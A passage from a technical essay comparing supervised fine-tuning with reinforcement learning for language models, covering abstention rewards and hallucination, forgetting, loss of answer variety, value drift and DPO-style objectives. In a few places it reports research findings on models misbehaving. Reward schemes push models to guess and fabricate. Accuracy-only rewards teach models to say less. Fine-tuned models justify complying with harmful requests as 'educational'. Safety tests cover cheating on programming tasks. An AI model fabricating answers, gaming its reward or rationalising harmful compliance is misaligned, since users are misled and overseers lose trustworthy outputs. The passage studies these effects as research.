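In reinforcement learning, the trainer doesn't need to know which facts the model has learned. The reference answer "Solo" can stay in the dataset, but it is used to check the model's answer. If the model has learned the fact, it tends to score well by stating it. If it guesses, most guesses are wrong, and the reward makes guessing less likely.

How much less likely depends on the reward. Give a correct answer 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer $-c$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects $p - c(1-p)$ from answering, which is better than abstaining when

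$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $c = 3$ it is 75%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Goldberg suggests a small positive reward $a$ for abstaining, which raises the threshold to $(a+c)/(1+c)$, or 60% for $a = 0.2$ and $c = 1$.

Suppose that during training a model answers the Han Solo question eight times, giving six wrong titles and saying "I don't know" twice. With no penalty for wrong answers, all eight score zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of $c = 1$, the mean score is −0.75. Each wrong title then scores 0.25 below the mean and each "I don't know" scores 0.75 above it, so training makes abstaining more likely. Now suppose there is no penalty and one of the six titles is right by luck. The mean is 0.125, and since "I don't know"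 and a wrong title both score zero, training discourages them equally.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, Vempala argues that post-training encourages fabrication by penalising "I don't know" as much as an error. In their 2025 paper of the same name, they examined ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer who wants a high score on the other nine has a reason to train the model to guess. The four researchers propose stating in each question how confident the model must be to answer and the penalty for a wrong answer. A well-behaved model would then answer less often when the penalty is higher.

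The same work traces part of the problem to pretraining, which happens before any contractor writes a demonstration. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a well-calibrated base model will get roughly a fifth or more of them wrong. So Schulman's mechanism can only be one of several sources of fabrication.

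His remedy also relies on the model having some internal sign of what it knows. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their answers were right, though less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of task. Without such a sign, a penalty can only make the model more or less cautious on all questions alike. If it estimated a 40% chance of being right on every question, then with $c = 1$ it would do best to abstain every time, even on the 40% it would have got right.

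Reinforcement learning can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Goldberg suggests first demonstrating the phrase on some questions, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use it. He also warns that the model may overuse the phrase, and that it is hard to design a reward that prevents this.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They built short factual questions from Wikidata and put each one to PaLM 2-M, a pretrained Google model, many times with different example prompts. They used the answers to sort the facts into four groups, from those the model always got right to those it never got right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

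The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got worse at questions it could previously answer, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples it had learned. After long training on unknown facts alone, it answered about 26% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 38% when the researchers stopped early. On questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, accuracy was about 96% with early stopping and 56% without. Accuracy stayed near 43% even after long training on facts the model sometimes got right, so the loss came from the unknown facts rather than the extra training itself.

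It is less clear whether the new facts lowered accuracy in the way Schulman described. The model in these runs always had to answer, so a fall in accuracy could mean that it had learned to guess, or that the new facts had interfered with the old ones. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", training for longer did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. But that change removes both the new facts and the practice at guessing, so the result fits either explanation.

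Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the habit in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They varied the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in the training set. Much as Schulman predicted, the models' answers to unfamiliar test questions drifted towards the kind used in those examples, whether specific claims or admissions of ignorance.

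*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with longer answers. The researchers had a model write biographies, once from memory and once with access to retrieved documents, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each set. The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, but training on them produced the less accurate model. That model had learned to write in more detail than it could support from memory.

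*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge from Token and Parameter Levels* (Ye et al., 2025) also finds that more fine-tuning can damage recall. The researchers tested five models from the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families on factual questions without reference material. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on only 240. Results also varied by more than 12% depending on how well the model already knew the facts it was trained on. The researchers could recover some of the lost performance by undoing many of the parameter changes, which suggests that the models still had at least some of the knowledge.

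### Copying ChatGPT's manner

Schulman's prediction about small models that copy large ones was tested within weeks. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

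Tests with answer keys gave different results from the crowd workers' ratings. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter base model got 20% right, but only 15% after training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT got 31%. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its knowledge, and the crowd workers had mostly judged the style.

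One result fits Schulman's argument less well. When the researchers trained the same model on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling the test, its accuracy rose to 27%, even though many of those answers must also have contained facts that the smaller model lacked. But the benchmark score counts only correct answers and doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. A model that guesses more often can therefore score higher while also making up more facts, so neither the fall to 15% nor the rise to 27% measures fabrication directly.

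### Finding out what the model knows

Goldberg's conclusion that reinforcement learning is required depends on the trainer not knowing what the model knows. But a trainer can find out much of this by testing the model. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first runs the pretrained model on every question in the training set and compares its answers with the reference answers. When the two match, the method ends the demonstration with a statement that the model is sure; otherwise, it adds a statement that the model is unsure. Ordinary SFT on these demonstrations follows. The resulting models were better than conventionally fine-tuned models at separating questions they could answer from those they couldn't, and the skill carried over to tasks outside the training set.

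The same approach can set a threshold. If a trainer samples 20 answers to each question, demonstrates the correct answer when at least 15 are right, and demonstrates "I don't know" otherwise, SFT will train the model toward roughly the same cutoff as a penalty of 3. The frequency of correct samples is only a rough measure of confidence, and fine-tuning can change what the model knows after the trainer has written the labels. Still, supervised training can teach a model to abstain in the right places.

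SFT may be less precise than methods that also learn from preferences at teaching a model when to decline a question. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared these methods using a dataset they built from trivia questions for one particular model. All of the methods taught the model to decline many questions it would have got wrong. SFT also made it refuse questions it could answer, and training on preferences reduced this.

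Ordinarily, a person writes demonstrations without consulting the model. R-Tuning instead samples the model's own answers, checks them and then decides what to demonstrate. Schulman's argument therefore establishes that a trainer needs feedback on what the particular model gets right, but not that this feedback must come as a reward.

### Did InstructGPT make up less?

As Schulman himself pointed out, human raters don't give the reward in the formula above. He thought that OpenAI's reward model, which was trained on comparisons, gave too weak a signal of how much worse a false answer was. Raters often lack the information to check a claim, so they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are even harder to check, since there may be one wrong line among a hundred good ones.

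In their summary of results, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, where the answer should contain only what is in the prompt, compared with 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had neither SFT nor reinforcement learning, so this difference, which people often cite as a success for RLHF, doesn't separate the effects of the two. A table in OpenAI's announcement compares the model trained with SFT alone to the one that also had reinforcement learning, though it combines the model sizes.

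| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Supervised fine-tuning had reduced fabrication to 7.8%, but the reinforcement-trained models fabricated more than twice as often. (The announcement gives 17.2% for InstructGPT, and the paper gives 21%.) One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from judgements that put helpfulness first.

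This is evidence against any general claim that RLHF stops models from making things up. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument, because in closed-domain tasks the prompt contains the facts, so there is little mismatch between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows. Goldberg had said that demonstrations work well for such tasks.

TruthfulQA, where the model has to answer from memory, is closer to the case Schulman had in mind. The appendix to the InstructGPT paper reports how many answers other models judged to be true, and how many they judged to be both true and informative, as shares of the total. From these shares, one can calculate how often each 175-billion-parameter model said something false and how often it said something true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". The last row for each prompt shows a version trained without the ordinary pretraining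 text that Ouyang and colleagues mixed into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | Model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions and answers | SFT | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| | InstructGPT | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |
| | Without pretraining text | 24.5% | 0.3% | 75.2% |
| The same, plus an instruction to abstain unless certain | SFT | 14.8% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
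| | InstructGPT | 39.0% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| | Without pretraining text | 5.6% | 35.6% | 58.8% |

If uninformative answers count as abstentions and $c = 1$, SFT scores −21 points per 100 questions on the first prompt and InstructGPT scores +40. When the prompt includes an instruction to abstain, SFT scores +6 and InstructGPT −8. The version of InstructGPT trained without the added pretraining text scores more than 50 on both prompts. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to have made InstructGPT worse at following the instruction to abstain. The added pretraining text is the more likely cause.

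These results favor reinforcement learning on questions of knowledge, even with an ordinary preference reward, but they test the argument only indirectly. A model that gets a TruthfulQA question wrong may be repeating a myth it has read many times, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. That is a different failure from inventing the title of a film it has never come across.

### Rewards that allow for "I don't know"

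By 2025, researchers were training models on rewards much closer to the one in the formula. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%. Training with this reward reduced fabrication by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning across four benchmarks of factual questions. The gains held across model families, with or without retrieved documents. Both sides of the comparison used reinforcement learning, so the result shows the value of the reward rather than of the algorithm.

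A pass-or-fail reward can teach a model to guess when it should decline. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) wrote mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, so models should have declined to answer. After standard reinforcement learning on solvable problems, models declined more than 80% less often. That training never rewarded a refusal but sometimes rewarded a guess. When unsolvable problems made up 10% of the training data, models regained most of their tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

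The difference also appears in released models. When OpenAI announced the paper by Kalai and colleagues, it compared two of its own reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. The older model is therefore two points more accurate. But if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4, while a model that always abstained would score zero. OpenAI didn't isolate which part of the training made the difference, so the comparison is more useful for deciding how to score models than how to train them.

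All these questions have short answers that a program can check. For long answers, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward calculated by splitting a response into claims and checking them against search results. Rewarding accuracy alone failed because the models learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong. With detail and relevance added to the reward, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and the answers became more detailed.

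## Generalisation, forgetting and variety after each kind of training

Training on one set of prompts also changes how a model responds to others. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. The models became much more accurate, but one gave a carbohydrate value for the message "Hello, world!" Across the three models, the share of requests unrelated to food that they recognised as such fell from 98.8% before fine-tuning to 22.6% afterwards.

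People often use "generalisation" loosely for three different outcomes:

- generalisation proper, which is how well the model does the trained task on unfamiliar inputs, such as a meal described in another language;
- retention, which is how much of its earlier ability survives, such as recognising a greeting;
- variety, which is how much its answers differ when it answers the same prompt repeatedly.

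A model can generalise a new skill and still forget an old one. On meals described in languages other than English, the average error of the estimates fell from 85.6 to 59.6, so the new skill had generalised. But the share of answers in the user's own language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

Most experiments on generalisation and forgetting use verifiable rewards on puzzles or mathematics, and their results may not hold for rewards learned from preferences.

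### Two directions of divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The sum weights each answer by its probability under $p$. SFT puts the demonstrators first. Its loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrators}\,\|\,\text{model})$ plus a constant that the model can't affect. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty puts the model first. Rearranging the objective $J(\theta)$ shows that maximising it is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where the target is

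$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose visitors ask the way to a village across a lake. The paths to the left and right are both good, but going straight on leads into the water. The target distribution therefore has two peaks, one at left and one at right, and a developer has to choose between two imperfect models.

| | Left | Straight on | Right | KL(target ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ target) |
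|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | | |
| Spread-out model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One-sided model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The SFT divergence is large when a model gives little probability to something demonstrators often write. The spread-out model therefore does better on it, even though it sends a third of the visitors into the lake. The reinforcement learning divergence is large when a model often writes something that is rare under the target. The one-sided model does better on this measure, although it almost never mentions the path on the right, because dropping one of two equal peaks adds only about 0.7.

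A model flexible enough to match the target exactly would bring both divergences to zero, so the direction matters most when the model can't match it or training stops early. But reinforcement learning can also narrow the target itself. Suppose the reference model splits its answers evenly between the two paths, and the left path earns a reward of 1 while the right, which is muddier, earns 0.8. With $\beta = 0.05$, the target makes the left path $e^{4}$, or about 55, times as likely as the right, so the best policy recommends it 98% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy recommends the left path about 60% of the time. If the rewards were equal, it would keep the even split.

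The theory therefore predicts that reinforcement learning will reduce variety when acceptable answers differ in score, and that a stronger KL penalty will preserve more of it.

### Less varied summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, confirmed the first prediction but not the second. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa model to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, so the reward was learned from preferences. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the model after RLHF.

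The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the supervised fine-tuned model's, in word sequences and in meaning as measured by a separate language model. The two models did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, the number of contradictions between answers. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF, so the model had moved towards one style regardless of topic.

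The researchers had used $\beta = 0.05$. When they raised it, performance fell, as expected, but the variety of summaries for each post fell too. The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the best policy under the penalty, but a real training run may not reach that policy. Kirk and colleagues did not determine why variety fell. They saw no meaningful loss of variety in models trained to follow general instructions, though they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

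SFT may affect variety as well. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

The loss of variety matters little to someone who wants one good summary, but it matters more for writing fiction, generating many different test prompts, and any method that samples several answers and keeps the best.

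### A higher score or a smaller drop

Kirk and colleagues also compared SFT and RLHF models on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against a reference answer, and the RLHF models did better on both kinds of input. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier tested Reddit-trained models on news articles, but had not separated the effect of each training stage.

A higher score on unfamiliar inputs does not by itself show better generalisation. A model that falls from 60% to 45% still beats one that falls from 40% to 30%, even though it loses more points. On news articles, the SFT and RLHF models' scores dropped by about the same amount. The drops were also similar on a public set of varied instructions, though RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points. The RLHF model's score fell much less than the SFT model's only on the hardest test, where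 each prompt contained several instructions that built on one another.

A learned reward helped everywhere, with some evidence that it helped more on less familiar prompts. RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which may have influenced the judge.

### Cards and street directions

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found a much sharper contrast with a verifiable reward. In one task, a model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. In the other task, the model follows directions through a city. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and is tested with "left" and "right".

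Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued with either reinforcement learning or more SFT. The table shows success under the changed rule, measured per hand for the card game and per step for navigation.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
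| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But the gains on cards were only three or four points, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT may also reflect habit more than lost understanding, since a model that keeps writing "northeast" when the allowed actions are "left" and "right" fails even if it knows the route. The reinforcement learning setup let the model revise its answer after a program had checked it, and allowing more revisions improved generalisation. Chu and colleagues found that initial SFT was still necessary because it stabilised the format of the answers.

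### Recovering what SFT had lost

Jin, Lv and colleagues (*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, 2025) repeated the card-game experiment, also with a verifiable reward, and tested the models at several points during SFT.

| Success under the changed rule | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

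Performance under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while performance under the old rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss but did not beat the best SFT checkpoint in either model. When SFT had gone on too long, reinforcement learning could not fully repair the damage. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that SFT has damaged.

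The evidence is thin. The paper reports Llama's recovery as 85%, but its own figures imply 75%. The percentages match whole numbers out of 234, so the test probably had 234 hands. If so, Qwen's fall and recovery were six hands each. Still, the experiment shows a weakness in comparisons that test a model only at the end of SFT. Stopping SFT earlier would have kept much of what reinforcement learning later restored, but the model would have scored lower under the old rule.

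Jin and colleagues also repaired much of the damage without reinforcement learning. They found that SFT had mostly rotated the main directions of the model's weight matrices and barely changed their strengths. Restoring the strongest fifth of the original directions, or those in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70 to 80% of the performance under the new rule.

### When SFT generalises

When a model is fine-tuned on long written reasoning, stopping too early can limit its gains on other tasks. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned pretrained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems. A larger model had written the solutions, and a program had removed those with wrong answers. After one pass through the data, the models showed the familiar pattern of much better mathematics and little or no gain elsewhere. Over eight passes,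 scores on programming, science and following instructions dipped, then rose above their starting level.

The choice of examples made a large difference, as their results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show.

| Training examples | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with full reasoning, checked | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
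| The same with only the final summaries | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| A public mathematics set with poorer solutions | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game with full reasoning | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The last row is the most striking, because its game closely resembles the card game in which models trained with SFT had seemed only to memorise. Ren and colleagues think that models learn procedures from long reasoning, such as checking a step and going back, that are useful in other subjects. The worked solutions for the card game had no such reasoning. The results for the public set show that SFT on poor examples can make a model worse at almost everything.

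Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Weaker models gained less and sometimes copied only the length of the reasoning. Models also became less resistant to harmful requests, as their reasoning produced justifications for complying, such as that an answer was for educational purposes.

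This shows that imitation can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues looked for the conditions under which SFT works, and one was the use of a program that checked the answers. Feedback had therefore shaped the demonstrations before training began.

### How far a model moves

Forgetting is a more persistent problem. Besides their nutrition models, Tang and colleagues tested eight models fine-tuned for mathematics and eight for programming, most of them popular public releases. Across all 19 models, scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points. Many of the tests require a particular format, such as writing the solution to a problem in lower case, so part of the drop comes from the models' rigid style. The models were also fine-tuned for narrow specialties, and the broad mixtures of training data that developers use to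 build assistants probably cause less forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) link forgetting to the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. They argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because on-policy training tends to find a solution close to the start. Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" 30% of the time, "four" 30% of the time and something wrong otherwise. Rewarding either correct form can lead to an even split between them, at a divergence of $\ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51$ from the starting model. SFT on a teacher who always writes "four" also makes the model always correct, but at a divergence of $\ln(1/0.3) = 1.20$, more than twice as large.

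*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used a verifiable reward on pictures of handwritten digits, where several labels counted as correct. Two versions of SFT, trained on different but equally correct labels, forgot different amounts, and both forgot more than reinforcement learning did.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025), which also uses verifiable rewards, attributes the better retention to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty. If so, the model forgets less because it trains on its own answers, not because of the reward, and other methods that train on the model's own answers, such as self-distillation, should also reduce forgetting.

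### How a preference for "four" can cause mistakes

Liang and colleagues explain why learning to write "four" instead of "4" can damage other things a model has learned. They use a very simple two-class classifier in which each class has several equally correct labels. The reward is verifiable and doesn't depend on which correct label the model chooses.

One analysis splits each label's score into a part for its meaning and a part for its style. SFT and reinforcement learning push the meaning part in the same direction, though reinforcement learning takes smaller steps. In the style part, SFT copies the teacher's preference among labels with the same meaning. Exact reinforcement learning never creates such a preference if the model starts without one, because those labels all earn the same reward.

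Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, and the model scores "yes" and "yep" at 1.0 and "no" and "nope" at 0.8, based on their meaning. The model answers correctly. It then goes through SFT on another task, where the teacher always writes "no" rather than "nope". This adds 0.5 to the score for "no" and subtracts 0.5 from the score for "nope". "No" now scores 1.3, higher than "yes" at 1.0, so the model gets the first question wrong even though the meaning scores haven't changed.

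Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every demonstration is correct. Starting from a model with perfect accuracy, SFT makes errors on both the old and the new task for part of training, while reinforcement learning makes none. The proof assumes that the teacher's style preference is stronger in one class than in the other, and that the new inputs are off-centre in a certain sense. It also assumes that training uses exact averages instead of sampled answers, and that the starting model has no stylistic preferences, which isn't true of any real language model. This kind of drift would disappear if the teacher used all the equivalent labels equally often, so varied wording in the demonstrations should reduce it.

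### When models take on opinions

This leaves open which stage gives a model its values. If demonstrations contain little information about preferences, one would expect a model's opinions to form mainly during training on comparisons. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Drifts* by asking Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points in training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

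The models' opinions changed mostly during SFT, and quickly. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an OpenAI model, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. When trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the same model became more supportive of immigration instead. Neither dataset was built to teach opinions, but the model learned the most common stance in each, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

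The researchers then trained the models on two popular sets of preference comparisons, using PPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, but on climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

The comparisons explain much of the stability, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in length, tone or style, and rarely in opinion. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote 9,453 new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway. PPO, the only one of the three methods that samples new answers during training, barely moved the model in either direction, though the shift was larger with a weaker KL penalty.

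Comparisons can therefore teach values, but only those on which the paired answers differ. Demonstrations teach values whether or not anyone intends it, which is a reason not to treat SFT as a stage that teaches format and leaves values for later. This is compatible with the argument that demonstrations leave preferences unstated, because a model can copy how often its demonstrators take each side without learning which of two answers they would prefer.

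Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar, informal result from a much larger system. Researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, these models scored much like the released versions, which had also had reinforcement learning. The team warns against extending the claim to other model families. Choosing better examples is also difficult. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, the same team reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

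### How much better SFT can do

A developer can also modify the SFT loss so that training changes the model less. In ordinary SFT, the least probable tokens dominate training, because a demonstrated token with a probability of 0.01 adds nearly seven times as much to the loss as one with a probability of 0.5. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the original model gave it. At the start of training, the two tokens would add 0.05 and 0.35 to this weighted loss.

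A small Llama model scored 31.4% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 10,000 medical questions, it scored 33.4% with ordinary SFT and 35.8% with this weighting. Earlier methods had taken the weights from the model as it trained, which kept raising the probability of outputs that were already likely. Taking them from the original model raised pass@16 (success in at least one of 16 attempts) by 14.76 points on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, so it also preserved useful variety. The method slows learning where the demonstrations contain facts the model lacks, but that may sometimes be an advantage, because training on such facts can encourage fabrication.

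The case that SFT merely memorises is much weaker when a strong pretrained model is trained on checked reasoning for enough passes. Early stopping, varied wording and a loss that keeps the model near its starting point should reduce forgetting, though probably not to the level of on-policy training, because the model still learns from text it didn't generate. None of these experiments compares well-tuned SFT with well-tuned reinforcement learning on the same tasks and with the same budget.

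The advantage Kirk and colleagues found on unfamiliar, many-step instructions is harder to explain away. Later studies defending SFT mostly trained models on problems with checkable answers, where a program can pick out good demonstrations. Kirk and colleagues used a learned reward on open-ended requests, and their SFT model had already been trained to copy answers from DaVinci003, which was itself trained with RLHF.

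## Whether learning from feedback requires reinforcement learning

Moving from SFT to RLHF makes two changes at once. The model trains on its own answers instead of answers from a dataset, and it learns which answers are better instead of copying every answer it sees. Other methods make only one of these changes.

| | "Copy this" | "This one is better" |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from a fixed dataset** | SFT | Direct preference optimisation (DPO) |
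| **The model's own answers** | On-policy distillation; fine-tuning on the best of several samples | RLHF; online DPO |

DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons to favour the preferred answer in each pair, without sampling or a separate reward model. Online DPO samples several answers from the policy, uses a reward model to pick a good one and a bad one, and trains on that pair. On-policy distillation needs no scores, because the student learns to match a teacher's token probabilities.

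Fine-tuning on the best of several samples is harder to classify. The model generates several answers to each prompt, a scorer picks the best, and ordinary SFT then trains the model on the chosen answers. Feedback determines which answers are used, but the model is trained only to imitate them. The training is also strictly on-policy only until the first update, because after that the samples come from an earlier version of the model.

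### Copying the winners

In the earlier example, the model writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which earn rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If it writes four answers and a scorer keeps the best, the one kept is C 34% of the time, B 53% and A 13%. A model that learns to reproduce the kept answers raises its average reward from 0.25 to 0.61. If it then samples four new answers and learns from the best again, C rises to 81%, whereas further training on the first batch would have left it at 34%.

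With a pass-or-fail reward, copying the winners is very close to reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) compares it with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which multiplies each answer's SFT update by its reward. Failed answers have a reward of zero and drop out. If $N_+$ of $N$ sampled answers pass, then

$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta J} = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

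where the SFT loss is the average over the answers that passed. If two answers out of eight pass, REINFORCE takes the same step as SFT on those two, at a quarter of the size. The equivalence holds only while the answers come from the current model.

Subtracting the group's mean reward pushes a model away from bad answers, and a method that discards failures loses that push. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a model trained only on successes tends to stay close to whatever model wrote them, which limits its progress until the developer draws new samples. But discarding failures also avoids a risk, because training a model to make bad answers from an old dataset less likely can wreck it.

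### Is SFT already reinforcement learning?

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make a broader claim. When someone has filtered the demonstrations for quality, they argue, SFT maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Let $\mu$ be the source of the answers, which may be a person or another model, and let the reward be 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. Since any positive number $z$ satisfies $z \geq 1 + \log z$,

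$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)\right]$$

The first step requires $\mu$ to give nonzero probability to every answer the policy might write. The only part of the right-hand side that depends on the policy is the average log-probability of the answers that passed, which is the SFT objective on filtered data. Raising it therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

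The lower bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the source. If the model and the source give an answer the same probability, that answer contributes 1 to both the true objective and the bound. If the model is four times as likely as the source to write it, the answer contributes 4 to the true objective and 2.39 to the bound. If the model is a tenth as likely, the figures are 0.1 and −1.30, so SFT penalises a model heavily for neglecting one good answer even if it writes another instead. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each example by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under a reference model. They report that this method scores 66.7% on AIME 2024 and describe it as competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms.

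SFT can be written exactly as reinforcement learning, but only with an odd reward. *GFT* (2026) shows that the SFT update on a single demonstration equals a policy gradient whose reward is 1 if the model reproduces the demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise, with each success weighted by the inverse of its probability. If the model would write the demonstration once in a thousand tries, each success gets a weight of 1,000. This reward gives no credit to a correct paraphrase, so the equivalence doesn't affect the argument about unstated preferences. Whether to call SFT on filtered answers reinforcement learning is partly a matter of definition, but the filter does judge the answers, which explains why SFT on checked answers often performs so well.

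### From a reward to a loss on comparisons

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which appeared earlier as the target of reinforcement learning. With its normalising constant, it is

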